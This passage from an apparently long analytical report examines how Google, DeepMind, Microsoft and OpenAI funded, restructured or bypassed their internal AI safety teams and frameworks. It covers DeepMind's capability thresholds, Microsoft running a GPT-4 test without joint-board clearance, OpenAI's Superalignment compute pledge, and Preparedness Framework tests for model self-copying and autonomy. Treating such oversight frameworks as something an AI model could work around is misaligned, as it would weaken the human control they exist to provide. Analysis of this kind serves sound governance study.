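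Giving one senior executive responsibility for the work could have strengthened it, and Google said it had hundreds of people working on responsible AI and would hire more. But the new guidance gave product teams a larger say over research into their own products. By contrast, the Columbia board had recommended that the shuttle programme lose control over its own safety standards.

After Gebru's departure, Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had edited another paper on language models. He said the edits played down the problems he and his co-authors had found and removed references to Google's technology. Bengio left for Apple.

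After the affair, the conference that accepted the paper dropped Google as a sponsor, one academic turned down a $60,000 grant, and Dean admitted to a "reputational hit". Google still went ahead with its product plans, and in May 2021 it announced a larger role for language models in search.

Google later tightened its publication rules again, this time to stop competitors from benefiting. Fortune (2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind, which had by then absorbed Google Brain, had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Such an embargo can delay a safety finding, like any other, if the finding reveals how a model works.

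### What DeepMind asked for

DeepMind's founders worried from the start about who would control their work, and they sought several kinds of protection. One was a condition of the 2014 sale to Google. Turner's essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who ran DeepMind, as saying that the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". A term like this bars the owner from one use of the technology but leaves it in charge of the budget, the staff and every other decision. Someone must also be able and willing to enforce the term, and after a sale the people who negotiated it usually work for the company that made the promise.

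The founders later sought a more ambitious change. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes their interest in a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

A nonprofit generally has no shareholders who can take its profits or sell it, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. As a nonprofit, DeepMind could have chosen its own leaders and decided what to release. If it had also owned its models, Google would have needed its permission to use them. Google could still have controlled its budget, because becoming a nonprofit would not have brought in any money.

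An ethics board could have protected particular decisions without changing who owned DeepMind, but only if Google could not dismiss its members and the board could block projects. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks over autonomy had ended and that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Most of its members would be senior Google executives, who could warn Google's chief executive but also worked for him.

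Google had reasons to refuse DeepMind independence. It had bought the laboratory and was paying for it, and an independent DeepMind could have withheld technology that Google was about to build into its main products. There is also a reasonable argument for the refusal. A nonprofit's self-appointed directors may answer to even fewer people than a listed company's managers do, and they too can be wrong about risk.

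Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, meaning ones that would hold without anyone's goodwill. He later worked on building trust with Google's leaders instead, so that he would be included in the discussion when a safety question came up. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis* says that Mallaby spoke with him for more than thirty hours. The biography is therefore a close record of Hassabis's thinking, but he was also explaining a negotiation he had lost, which may have shaped his account.

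### What DeepMind has instead

DeepMind now relies on internal councils and a written protocol, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose current version dates from 17 April. The framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it can fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities.

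Staff run early-warning evaluations before a new model's first release outside Google. They also set alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, so that they have time to prepare. If a model reaches a critical level, they must add safeguards and write a safety case before it can go to outside customers. The framework identifies the decision-makers only in general terms:

| Decision | Who makes it, in the framework's words |
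|---|---|
| Does an updated model need a new assessment? | "We" |
| Has a model reached a critical level? | "We", with internal and external experts "as needed" |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable for release? | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who reviews changes to the framework? | "The appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

An outsider can't tell whether the person at DeepMind who accepts the risk also runs the launch. DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, both internal. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed them among the bodies that could approve a response to an alert, but the current version mentions neither. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the current version's one-paragraph governance section thin. It still rates the update an improvement overall, mainly because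 the update adds lower thresholds for less severe harm and stronger security.

The decision-makers also have wide discretion. When they judge whether a release is acceptable, they may consider that a rival's model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, because it adds less danger, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

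Staff may also respond to an alert by moving the alert threshold if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This option is reasonable because a threshold can be set too low. NASA's engineers had similar reasons each time they accepted more damage to the shuttle's seals.

Publication is another weak point. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that summarises a model's safety tests, until April. Critics said people were using the model before anyone outside the company could check the tests. Google replied that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. The current framework still sets no deadline for publishing results. If a model poses a serious danger that safeguards have not removed, Google DeepMind "aim[s]" to share relevant information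 with governments.

### A proposal from inside

In 2026 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, tried to get Google to accept a binding ban on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The American defence department was then pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their technology. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee compliance. By his account, he sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior staff gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied.

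Google signed a deal with the Pentagon a few weeks later. Turner writes that he learned of it late at night from a group chat and that Google never announced it internally. He left on 9 June 2026.

Turner is the only source for much of this, and in a longer essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he tells readers to discount his descriptions of private conversations because they can't check them. There is other evidence of the broader dispute. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees publicly said they had resigned over the April deal.

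The episode is also an imperfect test of a safety team's mandate, because Turner was campaigning on a company contract, which was outside his job as a research scientist. A company can reject an employee's policy proposal without weakening its testing of models. The case is better evidence about Hassabis's influence within Google. In February 2025 he had co-written the announcement that removed Google's bans on weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles. Turner argues that the Pentagon contract made no binding concession to the staff who objected. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and nobody outside the talks can rule that out.

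Influence over a company's decisions also depends on the person who holds it, and that person can change roles. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of DeepMind to become its chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took charge (Fortune, 2026).

### Would a separate DeepMind have been safer?

The Pentagon deal is the best argument for legal separation. The condition of sale that Hassabis described did not prevent the deal, either because it had lapsed, because it did not cover the models involved or because nobody enforced it. If DeepMind had been independent and owned its models, its directors would have had a duty to object, and Google would have needed their consent.

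Dependence on Google's money weakens this argument. In an invented example, an independent DeepMind spends $3bn a year, all of it from Google, and holds $1.5bn in reserve. If its directors refused a request and Google stopped paying, they would have six months to find another backer, which would also want something in return. The directors would know this before they refused, so Google would seldom have to make the threat. Computing power would be harder to replace than cash, because another company's data centres may have no room and moving the work takes time.

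Long-term funding would have helped more. If Google had committed to five years of money and chips, with no right to cancel over a safety decision, the directors would have risked far less by refusing. But Google would probably have demanded a licence to use DeepMind's models in return, and a broad enough licence would have let it sign the Pentagon contract anyway. The funding and licensing terms would therefore have mattered at least as much as the legal form.

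Separation would also have protected DeepMind from Google, but a safety team would still have depended on DeepMind's own leaders for pay, computing power and permission to publish. Those leaders wanted to build the most capable AI in the world. Anthropic faces the same problem internally, even though a trust has voting rights over its board. The Ethical AI team was part of Google Brain in 2020, so DeepMind's independence would not have helped it. The team needed the right to learn who had objected to its paper and to appeal to someone outside the research division's management.

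## Microsoft's two responsible-AI groups

Microsoft had several groups that tried to keep its AI products from causing harm, and two of them fared differently under the same chief executive. The Ethics and Society team, which worked beside product designers, shrank from about 30 members in 2020 to about seven after October 2022 and none after March 2023. The Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company and reviews sensitive uses of AI, survived the same cuts.

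The office may have been hard to remove because it writes the rules. Or Microsoft may have needed the office, but not the team, to deal with customers and regulators. Formal powers might protect safety teams if the first explanation is right, and outsiders with a reason to ask for their work might do so if the second is.

### Writing rules and applying them

The office's main tool is the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook whose second version Microsoft published in June 2022. It turns principles such as fairness and accountability into requirements for product teams. Early in development, a team must complete an impact assessment that describes what the system is for and whom it could harm. The team must also report any sensitive use to the office and follow its guidance. A use is sensitive if it could affect somebody's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically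 or psychologically, or threaten human rights. Software that ranks job applicants would qualify because it could affect their life opportunities.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a similar review, in which a committee had to approve sensitive uses, and they mostly liked it. Interviewees said that a checklist might not change a product by itself, but that it alerted expert reviewers, who could then raise the matter with the product team. The study does not name their companies, so these comments are evidence about the method but can't be used to judge Microsoft.

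The Ethics and Society team did the more practical work. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team included engineers, designers and philosophers. They invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might hurt people. One former employee said that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team showed them how, and wrote rules "in areas where there were none".

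According to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*, the team was part of Microsoft's Cognition group, which researches and builds AI services. The team's members therefore worked in the same group as the people whose products they examined, and had daily contact with them.

### The cut and the closure

In October 2022 a reorganisation reduced the team to about seven people. In a meeting, audio of which Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, said there was "very very high" pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the organisation.

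One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the team had always worried about Microsoft's negative effects on society. "I don't think I will," he replied, because the pressures would remain the same. He also told the staff that the team was "evolving" rather than disappearing, because more of the work would now happen inside product teams. Most members got other jobs at Microsoft. Those who stayed on the team said there were too few of them to carry out their plans. About five months later, on 6 March 2023, Montgomery told them on a video call that Microsoft was closing the team.

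Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for putting its AI principles into practice, but it gave no figures. "Accountable" could describe a full-time specialist or an engineer who fills in a form twice a year, so the number of people could have risen while the time spent on the work fell.

Montgomery's remarks are unusually direct evidence of organisational pressure, but they explain the October cut better than the March closure. The closure was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 people across Microsoft, when managers throughout the company had to find savings. Closing the team saved so little that Microsoft could easily have kept paying for its work if it had valued it. At a hypothetical $400,000 a person, the seven employees would cost $2.8m a year. Microsoft had told investors that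 each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2bn a year, roughly 700 times as much.

A dispute over Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures with OpenAI's DALL-E system, gives some idea of how much the team's advice had counted. Testers had found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own work. In a 2022 memo, the team proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace to sell an artist's work to users who searched for it. Employees say Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo. It may well have made other changes, but outsiders can't judge whether they dealt with the problem without knowing what they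 were.

### What ethics staff reported at other companies

Moving ethics work into product teams isn't obviously a bad idea. Two interview studies show that many people who do this work have asked for something like it.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. They left out people who only did research, because they wanted to hear from those whose work directly affected products. Fourteen worked only on responsible AI, and 11 did it in their own time on top of their official job. Most interviewees said their employers acted only when bad press or a legal threat forced them to. Some used this to their advantage by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

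Few of these practitioners could ensure that a decision was followed. One data scientist, a volunteer, had seen ethical problems but said that "more senior people are making the decisions". Several others said colleagues listened to them because they were senior, an influence that would not pass to whoever took over the job.

Employers most often judged the interviewees on work that brought in revenue. People embedded in product teams had to express their results in clicks, new users or customers lost, even where those figures had little to do with the harm. Some thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than no metrics. Volunteers also had trouble presenting the work in their performance reviews, so an investigation that kept a biased model off the market might not help them get promoted.

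Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork about three years later and found much the same. Their interviews lasted 30 to 70 minutes, and they spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and online seminars. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit would ask what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no answer. Someone once told Dave, who later left his employer because he had no protection as a whistleblower, that everything else would change if he could persuade the chief executive to make ethics one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the few figures that guide every team.

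Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning but not on ethics. One of them, a director called Siva in the study, had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said small teams couldn't audit every product and that ethical problems "rarely surface" at a well-managed company. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Six acquaintances are far too few for an estimate, but their replies make it more plausible that much of a company like Microsoft could be unaware of a central team of 30.

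Both studies also found that people who objected took a personal risk. Rakova and colleagues describe volunteers who sometimes put their careers at risk to investigate a model before launch. Sam, a former employee of a large company interviewed by Ali and colleagues, said that loudly calling for more checks was risky because the process didn't allow for it. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

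Neither study can show how often objections succeed, because both sets of researchers found many of their interviewees through referrals. Still, they heard similar complaints several years apart.

The studies partly support Montgomery's plan. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their advice worked best when a product was still an idea, and advising that early is easier from inside the product team. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed imagined a future in which responsible-AI work was part of every product process. But they also wanted reviews before each new feature was released, and goals for product teams that included the effect on society. Montgomery described product teams under orders to move faster. Moving an ethicist into such a team without changing what its manager gets promoted for mainly separates the ethicist from their former colleagues.

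### A board that could say no

Rakova and colleagues also presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside investors, to have a veto that no other consideration could override. The participants had chosen to attend, so the result shows what committed people want. An absolute veto would also have the flaw described earlier, that its holder loses nothing by causing needless delay.

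Microsoft already had something close to a release veto, shared with OpenAI. In its response to the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or before either company built it into a product. In an update for the same summit, OpenAI said that the board approved either company's decisions to deploy such models but had no say over whether to train them. GPT-4 was the first model to require a review.

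Microsoft had already bypassed the board by then, according to later reports. The allegation became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, spoke to the New York Times. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) relays his claim that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in Bing, its search engine, without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer called this Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article, and suggested that confidentiality agreements might explain why the group of employees he helped organise said so little.

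An investigation by The New Yorker added more detail in April 2026. According to Madhyamam's summary of it, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in 2022 on users in India, without their knowledge and without clearance from the joint board. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first denied the allegation, but Madhyamam reports that the company later confirmed the test. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, reportedly learned of the episode from an employee who approached her as she left a meeting in December 2022.

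Former OpenAI staff had some reason to blame a partner, but Microsoft's confirmation makes it much harder to doubt that the basic event happened. Some details of how the companies handled it are still uncertain.

In February 2023, after the new Bing chatbot had told a journalist that it loved him, Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have met similar behaviour months before. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That statement leaves unclear which model Indian users were talking to in 2022, though it may be accurate about 2020. Microsoft did not confirm until March 2023 that the public preview of the new Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, as GeekWire reported.

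Microsoft may have skipped the board in good faith, because someone there thought that a limited test was not a deployment or that an unfinished model did not yet fall under the agreement. Google made a similar distinction when it called its first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. But the people in India were real users, and a review gives little protection if a product team can avoid it by calling a release something else. A better rule would apply as soon as anyone outside the two companies could use the model.

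OpenAI's warnings seem to have had limited effect on the public launch too. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had told Microsoft to expect "inaccurate or bizarre" answers if it put the early model into Bing Chat. Microsoft launched anyway, which was within its rights if the board had approved the release. Odd answers from a chatbot are also a much smaller harm than those the board existed to prevent. The India test is more serious because Microsoft had agreed to ask first.

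### Why the office survived

The power to write rules probably helped the Office of Responsible AI survive. Product teams need somewhere to send sensitive uses for review, so Microsoft could not close the office without changing the Standard or giving the job to someone else. The Ethics and Society team also wrote rules, but it seems to have relied on persuading product teams to follow them, and no launch had to wait for a replacement when Microsoft closed the team.

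Rule-writing can't be the whole explanation, because a company's executives can change its rules whenever they want. The India test is a clear case of decoupling, and it shows how little formal power may achieve in practice. The Deployment Safety Board had formal authority to stop a release by either company, which is more than most safety teams have, but Microsoft still ran the test.

The office's usefulness to Microsoft better explains why it survived. When the British government asked about safety in 2023, the company could point to the Responsible AI Standard and to a review process created "well ahead of regulation". It can give much the same answer to business customers who ask whether a product is safe to buy. The Ethics and Society team's documents were harder to show to outsiders. In its Image Creator memo, the team wrote that few artists had probably consented to their work being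 used as training data. Platformer notes that a team that spells out risks can cause legal trouble if its documents come out in a lawsuit. Nothing suggests that Microsoft closed the team for this reason, but the company had much less to gain from keeping it than from keeping the office.

Experience with privacy supports this. Rakova and colleagues cite research by Bamberger and Mulligan, who found that broadly worded privacy law made companies rely on the judgement of their in-house privacy experts, which gave those experts autonomy and power. By contrast, Sienna, a social scientist in the study by Ali and colleagues, said that unclear law made it harder to win support for her work. Enforcement may explain the difference, since executives have no reason to ask an expert what a vague law requires unless breaking it carries penalties.

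The two groups also held different positions in the company. The Ethics and Society team was part of the organisation that had to ship OpenAI's models, and the executive in charge of shipping them could refuse its appeal on the spot. An office that serves the whole company is less exposed to pressure from any one product executive. The bank studies found a similar advantage for risk officers who reported to the board.

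Comparing these two groups can't show which explanation is right, because the office had all the advantages at once. A better test would be an advisory team that customers insisted on even though it wrote no binding rules, or a rule-writing office that was unknown outside the company. Until someone finds such cases, usefulness to outsiders looks like the better explanation, mainly because it also accounts for why Microsoft wanted to keep the rules.

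If that is right, the office's survival is little evidence that it can delay a profitable launch. Customers and governments mostly see the Standard, and a company can satisfy them with a good document. They would learn more by asking how many sensitive uses the office had refused or sent back in the past year, and how many of those products Microsoft released anyway.

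## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

Microsoft gave no figures when it said that its responsible-AI work had grown, but in July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it then had to the problem its new Superalignment team would work on. OpenAI closed the team ten months later, and people who knew the team's work said the team had never received anything close to that amount.

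### What OpenAI promised

The Superalignment team focused on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI much smarter than any person. Developers correct today's models partly by having people judge their answers, but this stops working once the answers are too difficult for people to judge. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then scale up its work using vast amounts of computing power, without which the plan could not succeed.

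Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives two versions of the pledge. OpenAI first says it is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later says the same 20% will go "over the next four years" to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment, and that it expects "many teams to contribute". In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike also left open which version was meant, saying the computing power was for "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

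Both versions limit the pledge to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but many people understood it as a bigger promise. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give the project "over 20% of their computational resources". The South China Morning Post wrote of power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds as if later purchases would count too.

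### How a fixed amount shrinks

The difference matters because AI companies keep buying chips. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in July 2023 and that its total doubled every year. The pledge could then mean 20 units every year, or 20 units altogether, which OpenAI could spread evenly or provide mostly at the end.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total | 20 units every year | 5 units a year | 1 unit a year, then 17 |
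|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| All four | 1,500 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Even on the most generous of these readings, the share falls to 2.5% by the fourth year. Waiting also lets the company give up a smaller share of its chips, because 17 units would take up 17% of them in the first year but only about 2% in the fourth. But the researchers would then get most of their computing power just as their four years ran out.

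The meaning of "secured" is also uncertain. If the term included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the base would be larger and the team's share would shrink more slowly.

A company can't know how many chips it will own in four years, so promising a fixed amount of computing power is reasonable. But OpenAI's announcement gave neither that amount nor the total it was a fifth of, so readers could only picture a fifth of all the company's computing power.

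### The refused requests

In the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen sources who knew the Superalignment team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a far smaller share of the company's ordinary computing budget, which managers reassess every quarter.

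Researchers at OpenAI can also ask for "flex" computing power between the quarterly meetings. The sources said that senior managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

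One source said OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the promised 20% of computing power. The promise might have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. Leike supported their account under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The claim that OpenAI gave the team much less than a fifth of its 2023 computing power therefore seems fairly well supported.

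Whether OpenAI had broken its promise is less clear. Only about a fifth of the four years had passed when the team closed, and spreading the computing power evenly over the period would also have left the team well short of 20% by then. The refusals are stronger evidence against OpenAI than the percentage, since a company that meant to spend the full amount could easily have provided some of it each time the team asked. But Kahn doesn't report how often other teams' requests were refused, so the refusals may reflect a general shortage of chips.

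In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. But according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### Two resignations and a closure

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal, then publicly regretted it when the staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough standing to win an argument about chips. Five of them said the team's access to chips got worse after that. A sixth said the team had trouble getting chips from the start, which doesn't rule out the problem getting worse later.

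Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI in the same week in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for some time before reaching "a breaking point". OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

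Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reports that OpenAI called this integration, saying that its research teams would absorb the work and that the change had begun "weeks ago". If so, the resignations didn't cause the closure, and Leike may have seen it coming. Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". He and Greg Brockman, the company's president, also said they were willing to delay releases over safety. They emphasised rigorous testing, but testing the next model before launch differs from working out how to control models that haven't been built yet.

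The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, rejected two innocent explanations. The first was that the work had become obsolete and the team's leaders were clinging to their positions. Salib found this implausible because both men could easily have moved to prestigious work on making models more capable. The second was that OpenAI had honestly changed its mind about the danger. He argued that ten months was far too soon to drop a team set up to counter a threat to humanity.

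Salib's argument about obsolescence is persuasive, but he goes too far in claiming that the departures could only mean OpenAI had abandoned safety. Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive, which is reason enough to leave. Salib also says little about OpenAI's explanation that the same people would do the same work in other teams.

### The promise a year later

Five US senators (2024) wrote to Altman in July 2024 to ask, among other things, whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on "research on AI safety". They asked what steps OpenAI was taking if the answer was yes, and requested the actual percentage only if it was no.

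Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise of 20% of its computing power for safety research "over multiple years", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added in his letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, rather than belonging to one team. The next day, Altman promised "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" in a post reproduced by LatestLY. He mentioned neither the 2023 base for the 20% nor the four-year period. Read literally, his promise is much larger than the original, and its purpose is much looser.

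OpenAI was partly right about the original wording. In the announcement, it said it expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment had no clear claim to the whole 20%, although Kahn and Salib both wrote as if it had. But all of the computing power was for aligning superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Under the 2024 version, OpenAI could apparently count computing power it already used to test and filter its products.

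### What the pledge lacked

A workable pledge would have defined the quota. It could have specified 20% of the processor hours available each year from chips under contract on 5 July 2023, and listed which research counted. It also needed a minimum for each quarter and a rule that carried unused hours forward. The team could then have shown in its first quarter that it had received less than its quota, without waiting until 2027.

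Nobody outside management had the right to enforce the pledge either. The executives who turned down the team's requests could also decide whether the refusals were consistent with the promise. NASA's shuttle programme had similar control over how much safety checking it bought. At OpenAI, this would have changed if managers had needed a board committee's consent to cut the allocation, as long as the committee's members didn't owe their seats to the chief executive.

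The fourth missing element was a published account of how much computing power the team used, which would have been the easiest to supply. OpenAI could have reported this as a percentage every quarter without revealing how many chips it owned.

A rigid quota could waste computing power, because a new team of 25 may not have enough experiments ready to fill a fifth of a large company's machines. A rule that lent unused hours to other teams and returned them on request would prevent most of this waste. The Superalignment team was asking for more computing power than it had, so idle capacity can't have been the main problem.

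### Two more closures

OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. The team had advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person at most kinds of work. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that the team's economists moved under the new chief economist and the remaining members joined other teams.

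Brundage's farewell was friendly, and OpenAI offered to support his later research. But he wrote that the company's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive for him, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that there no longer seemed to be a place inside the company for that kind of work.

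Some of Brundage's projects were due to pass to Mission Alignment, a team that Altman had announced in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that team too in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and Achiam became "chief futurist". A spokesperson quoted by dev.ua called it a support unit that had explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and said the whole company now did this work. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disbands Mission Alignment Team, Elevates Josh Achiam to Chief Futurist* adds that OpenAI described the change as routine but didn't specify where the staff had gone.

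The three closures shouldn't carry equal weight as evidence. Superalignment was a research team that needed chips to work on a technical problem, AGI Readiness mostly gave advice, and Mission Alignment, if the spokesperson described it fairly, was hardly a safety team. Still, the transfer from AGI Readiness shows why it is hard to check a claim that a closed team's work was "integrated" elsewhere. The work can pass to another team that later closes too, and each step looks like an ordinary reorganisation.

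### Did the work continue elsewhere?

Safety work in general continued at OpenAI. In 2024 OpenAI listed ten safety practices, including tests before release and a rule against releasing models above a set level of risk. OpenAI (2025) described teams that monitor how people use its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to management, and a board committee that can delay a major release. The company set up that committee in the month it closed Superalignment. Nearly all of this work concerns models that are on sale or about to be, so it doesn't establish that anyone took over the research on superintelligence.

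Merging the teams could have helped that research by bringing it closer to the people who train models. But the handover went badly. The Verge reported that co-founder John Schulman would take over Leike's responsibilities, and about three months later, in August 2024, he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) cites a former researcher who said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on AGI safety had left by that August. Transformer had counted eight departures by May, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over an alleged leak. It also found that only three of ten contributors to a December 2023 post about Superalignment grants were still there, although at least two of those who had left were not alignment researchers. None of these counts includes new hires. A better test would count how many of the 25 reassigned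 people were still working on superintelligence alignment a year later, and how many newcomers had joined them.

Publications could help show whether OpenAI continued the research, if someone separated projects that began after May 2024 from papers that the old team had nearly finished. Even then, a drop in publications could mean that OpenAI was doing the research but keeping it private.

The research on superintelligence probably weakened in 2024, even if OpenAI's safety work as a whole grew. Managers had refused the team chips before it closed, and within three months of the closure both of its leaders and the man who was to replace Leike had left.

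Figures for computing power would be the best evidence of whether OpenAI has kept its pledge, and OpenAI would need to separate research on superintelligence from tests of current products. It has until July 2027 to meet the original pledge of a fifth of its 2023 computing power. After three years of growth, that is probably a small part of what it now owns, so it may already have used that amount several times over.

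## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework under launch deadlines

In December 2023, five months after its computing pledge, OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, a much more exact promise about dangerous models. It lists the abilities OpenAI tests for, the level at which each becomes too dangerous, and who decides how to respond. OpenAI replaced the first version in April 2025 and announced another rewrite in August 2026.

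### How the first version worked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dealt with catastrophic risks, meaning hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or death or severe harm for many people. It tracked four kinds of risk:

- cybersecurity, where a model helps someone attack computer systems
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- persuasion, where a model changes what people believe or do
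- model autonomy, where a model can copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without human help

Each risk had four levels. In cybersecurity, a model rated Medium might save skilled attackers more than half their time on important tasks. A model rated High could develop valuable attacks on well-defended targets by itself. A model rated Critical could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software.

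The Preparedness team scored each model twice, first without its safeguards and then with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was High or lower.

The Preparedness team had to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. It sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The group's chair sent each case to the leadership with recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The Safety Advisory Group had no veto, and OpenAI stated explicitly that leaders could decide without it.

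OpenAI also made two promises that could have helped staff under pressure. Independent auditors would check the scores, and the company would hold safety drills, ideally every year. The drills would include practice at withstanding "the pressures of our business or our culture".

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives several reasons for the revision. The company expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it needed safeguards it could rely on. It was also releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep up. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and stronger requirements for reducing them.

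| Clause | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
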